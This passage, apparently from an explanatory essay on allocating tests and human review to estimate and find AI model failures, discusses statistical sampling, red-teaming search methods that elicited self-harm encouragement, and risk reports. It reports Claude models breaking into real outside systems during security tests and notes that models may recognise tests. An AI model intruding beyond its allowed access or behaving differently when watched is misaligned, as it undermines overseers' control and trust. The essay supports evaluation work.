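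One aim is to estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible. If the tests follow the traffic, only ten of them are spreadsheet tasks. Those ten would produce two failures on average, but they could easily produce none or four, and that difference alone would move the estimate by 0.4 percentage points. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to do better. The number of tests in each slice should be proportional to

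*p* × √(*e*(1 − *e*))

where *p* is the slice's share of traffic and *e* is its predicted failure rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single test's result, which is largest when the rate is near 50%. The three products here are 0.0284, 0.0126 and 0.0040, so the rule assigns about 630 tests to general questions, 280 to medical questions and 90 to spreadsheets. This cuts the standard error of the estimate from about 0.21 to 0.14 percentage points. Tests that followed the traffic would need a budget of about 2,100 to be as precise. If some tests cost more than others, the developer should also divide each product by the square root of the cost per test.

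Someone who wants to find as many failures as possible should split the tests very differently. A thousand spreadsheet tests would reveal about 200 failures, compared with 20 for medical questions and one for general questions. But the 200 might all have the same cause, and then the developer would learn nothing new from most of them. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 14 tests on spreadsheets, 149 on medical questions and nearly 3,000 on general questions. A developer who wants examples from every slice could therefore run 163 tests on spreadsheets and medical questions and the other 837 on general questions, which would give a 57% chance of finding a failure among the general questions.

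To limit harm, the developer also needs to know how severe each failure is. Suppose a bad medical answer does 20 times as much harm as a failure in either of the other slices. A thousand medical tests would then find 20 failures with a total severity of 400, twice that of the 200 spreadsheet failures. To estimate the average harm per request instead of the failure rate, the developer can multiply each of Neyman's products by the slice's severity, which assigns roughly 100 tests to general questions, 885 to medical questions and 15 to spreadsheets.

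Finding a failure reduces harm only if it leads to a fix, and the value of a fix depends on how much traffic it affects. Halving the spreadsheet failure rate would prevent 100 failures per 100,000 requests, and halving the medical rate would prevent 90. The two fixes are worth almost the same even before counting severity, although a spreadsheet test is ten times as likely to reveal a failure.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

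Suppose that the developer follows Neyman's rule and finds one failure among the 630 general questions, six among the 280 medical questions and 17 among the 90 spreadsheet tasks. That is 24 failures in 1,000 tests, but reporting a failure rate of 2.4% would be wrong by a factor of about five, because the tests deliberately over-sampled the weak spots. To remove this bias, the developer should calculate the failure rate in each slice and weight it by the slice's share of traffic:

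0.9 × 1/630 + 0.09 × 6/280 + 0.01 × 17/90 ≈ 0.52%

This estimate is still coarse. Each failure on a general question adds 0.14 percentage points to it, while each spreadsheet failure adds only 0.01. The estimate would have been 0.38% with no failures on general questions and 0.67% with two.

Reweighting works only if every kind of request had some chance of being in the test. If the developer had spent all 1,000 tests on spreadsheets, no correction could recover the overall error rate. Entering a predicted error rate of zero into Neyman's rule is unwise for the same reason, because the rule would then assign that slice no tests.

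### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of general questions instead of the predicted 0.1%, and the other two predictions are right. The overall failure rate is then 1.28%, and general questions account for 70% of all failures. The table shows how three ways of splitting the tests would perform.

| General / medical / spreadsheet tests | Failures found if the forecast is right | Failures found if it is wrong | Standard error if right | Standard error if wrong |
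|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 90 / 10 | 5 | 13 | 0.21 points | 0.35 points |
| 630 / 280 / 90 | 24 | 30 | 0.14 points | 0.37 points |
| 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 200 | 200 | No estimate | No estimate |

With the correct rates, Neyman's rule would have assigned about 840, 120 and 40 tests, for a standard error of 0.34 points. The mistaken split is only slightly less precise, though it's now a little worse than allocating tests in proportion to traffic. The mistaken split also gives the developer a good chance of noticing the error in the forecast. Three or more failures among 630 general questions would have a 3% chance if the forecast were right, but a 95% chance at the higher rate. A developer who runs the tests in batches can then revise the forecast and reallocate the remaining tests.

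Testing only spreadsheets is much riskier. The developer would find 200 failures either way and might conclude that the forecast had worked well, yet miss the slice that causes most of the trouble.

### Keeping a reserve

This is a reason to set aside some tests that ignore the forecast. They can use requests drawn uniformly from traffic, or they can be exploratory, with people or programs trying things the forecast gives no reason to try.

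Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The automated search had missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed this set only in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. Searching the first set more carefully would not have helped, because the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to search.

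Reserving a tenth to a fifth of the budget for a uniform sample seems reasonable, but half would be hard to justify unless the forecaster had little experience with this type of model. In the example, moving 100 tests from spreadsheets to a uniform sample loses about 20 expected failures and gains half of one. Those 100 tests would have a 63% chance of revealing an unexpected kind of failure that affects 1% of requests, and 200 tests would have an 87% chance. For a failure that affects one request in 100,000, even the whole budget would have only a 1% chance. A uniform reserve therefore protects against large forecasting mistakes about common requests, and users would probably report many of those failures soon after release anyway.

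For very rare failures, searching widely with a filter that takes little compute is more promising than sampling uniformly. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. If each incident were a single transcript, a random sample of one million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. Anthropic scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

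The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but doesn't prove there were no more. A search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests that the same outside partner built, so the search may not work as well on other kinds of incidents.

### What guided searches have found

Active testing, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses predicted errors to choose which examples to test. A second model predicts the loss on each unlabelled example. The tester is more likely to label examples with a high predicted loss, then reweights the results to remove the bias this sampling introduces. Active testing extends Neyman's approach from slices to single examples.

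Red-teamers mostly want to find failures, so their tools, such as SURF, usually learn from the attempts that came closest to causing one. Rahn and colleagues' abstractive red-teaming searches for categories of request instead of single prompts. Categories are more useful to a forecaster, who can check how often real requests fall into them.

*BLOOM-WILT* directly compares guided and unguided search. It builds on BLOOM, an Anthropic tool that starts from a short description of a behaviour. A language model, the auditor, invents scenarios where the behaviour might appear, plays the user in each, and scores the resulting conversation from 0 to 10. The table shows the average score, as a percentage, across 100 scenarios meant to test whether the small model Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm. All the methods except the single attempt used the same amount of compute.

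| How the auditor searched | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt per scenario | 23.5% |
| Repeated attempts, keeping the best | 51.0% |
| Adding text chosen by an automatic search to its message | 31.7% |
| The same, but also inserting and deleting words | 33.5% |
| Revising its strategy after seeing earlier scores | 66.2% |

Learning from earlier scores clearly helped, but the two methods that searched over wording did worse than just trying again. A guided search leaves room for fewer attempts, so it has to improve each one enough to make up for the difference. These scores measure how strongly the behaviour appeared, so 66.2% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the conversations contained a failure.

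The project's most effective method also changed how the tested model chose its words. It favoured words that the model was likely to use both with and without instructions to show the behaviour, and excluded words that the unmodified model would almost never use. This change alone raised the score to 99.5%. The resulting conversations give a developer examples to study and train against, but are little help in estimating how often the behaviour would occur by chance. *BLOOM-WILT* also acknowledges that the auditor can only test scenarios it can come up with, so this kind of guidance doesn't replace exploratory tests.

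*PersonaTeaming* (2025) shows that a search can become more varied while finding fewer failures. In the study, a language model wrote attacks from the viewpoint of different people. With red-teaming expert personas, about 16% of attacks succeeded, roughly 45% more than with the baseline method, and the prompts were more varied. Ordinary-user personas also made the prompts more varied, but fewer of them succeeded than with the baseline. A developer might still use ordinary-user personas for part of the reserve.

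*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue from the research organisation Transluce, is the largest recent collection of results. The researchers searched six open-weight models for harmful or odd replies to a single message. One method used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested many prompts. Together, the methods found more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and produced over 175,000 transcripts. In one transcript, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. In another, the model Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout.

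Chowdhury and colleagues also sampled many replies to estimate how often each pattern occurs. Some appear in about 1% of replies and others almost every time. Like SURF's percentages, these frequencies are not failure rates in ordinary use. The size of the catalogue doesn't show how much the guidance helped, because measuring that requires knowing how many prompts the searches tried and what random prompts would have revealed.

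The searches also found transcripts that scored high because the grader made mistakes. For example, an early version of the self-harm grader counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label transcripts from the search, then revised the grader's instructions until its labels consistently matched theirs. It is therefore worth reserving some human review for the highest-scoring finds, where grading mistakes are likely to concentrate.

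### Ranking requests for review during use

Once the assistant is in use, the same forecast can determine which replies people check. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests a day and each review takes two minutes. Checking every reply would take more than 3,300 hours of work a day, so the developer starts with the slice of requests with the highest predicted failure rate and works down.

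| What people review | Requests | Failures among them | Share of all failures | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks | 1,000 | 200 | 43% | 33 |
| Spreadsheet tasks and medical questions | 10,000 | 380 | 81% | 333 |
| Everything | 100,000 | 470 | 100% | 3,333 |

Finding a failure takes 10 minutes of review for spreadsheets, 100 minutes for medical questions and more than 33 hours for general questions. Reviewers will also miss some of the failures they read.

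To decide where to stop, the developer can compare the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. A review is worth doing if

predicted failure rate > *c* / (*d* × *h*)

where *c* is the cost of a review, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices a failure, and *h* is the harm that catching it prevents. If a review costs $1, reviewers notice 80% of failures and each failure costs $40, the threshold is 3.1%, so only spreadsheet tasks are worth reviewing. If a medical failure costs 20 times as much, the threshold for medical questions falls to 0.16%, and people should review all of those too.

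A finer forecast can save much of this time. An assessor, which predicts success on individual inputs, might narrow half of the medical failures down to a tenth of the medical questions. Reviewing those 900 questions along with the spreadsheet tasks would take 63 reviewer-hours a day and cover 62% of all failures. The same prediction would be less useful for testing before release, because the developer can run more medical questions then.

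If reviewers read only the highest-ranked requests, nobody will see general questions start to fail more often, which is also the drawback of testing only spreadsheets. Reading 500 random general questions would take about 17 hours a day and should turn up three or four failures a week at the predicted rate. If the rate rose to 1%, reviewers would see about 35 a week.

### What a forecast can justify in a release decision

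A developer who can forecast where errors will concentrate has more options than releasing the whole model or holding it back. Leaving out the spreadsheet feature would reduce the overall failure rate from 0.47% to 0.27% and affect only 1% of requests. Having people review every spreadsheet instead would reduce it to 0.31%, if they catch and correct 80% of the spreadsheet failures.

Whether a predicted rate is low enough depends on how wrong the prediction could be. If the developer will accept a failure rate of up to 1%, a forecast of 0.47% can be too low by a factor of about two. OpenAI's deployment simulation was typically off by less than that, but its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. For failures that the developer can notice and undo, it may be reasonable to release the model and correct the forecast later. That isn't an option for a catastrophe, and tests alone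 can rarely show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough. A thousand tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

Developers therefore combine tests with other arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates known misalignment from misalignment the company may have missed. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than expected.

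METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

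Doubts about an assessment's methods matter because a reassuring result is weak evidence if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the assessment reports low risk for 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. A report of low risk would then reduce the chance of danger only to about 7%. If the assessment reported low risk for just 5% of dangerous models, the same report would reduce the chance to 0.6%. A developer can estimate the share of dangerous models an assessment misses by deliberately training models to misbehave and checking how many it catches, though planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises naturally.

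In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, and that similar behaviour might remain undetected.

A developer can also set a warning level in advance, well below the point of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Both can be true because such a threshold is meant to leave time to prepare. But if the risk is low mainly because a model can't yet do enough damage, the developer needs a new argument for each more capable model, even when its predicted failure rates haven't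 changed.
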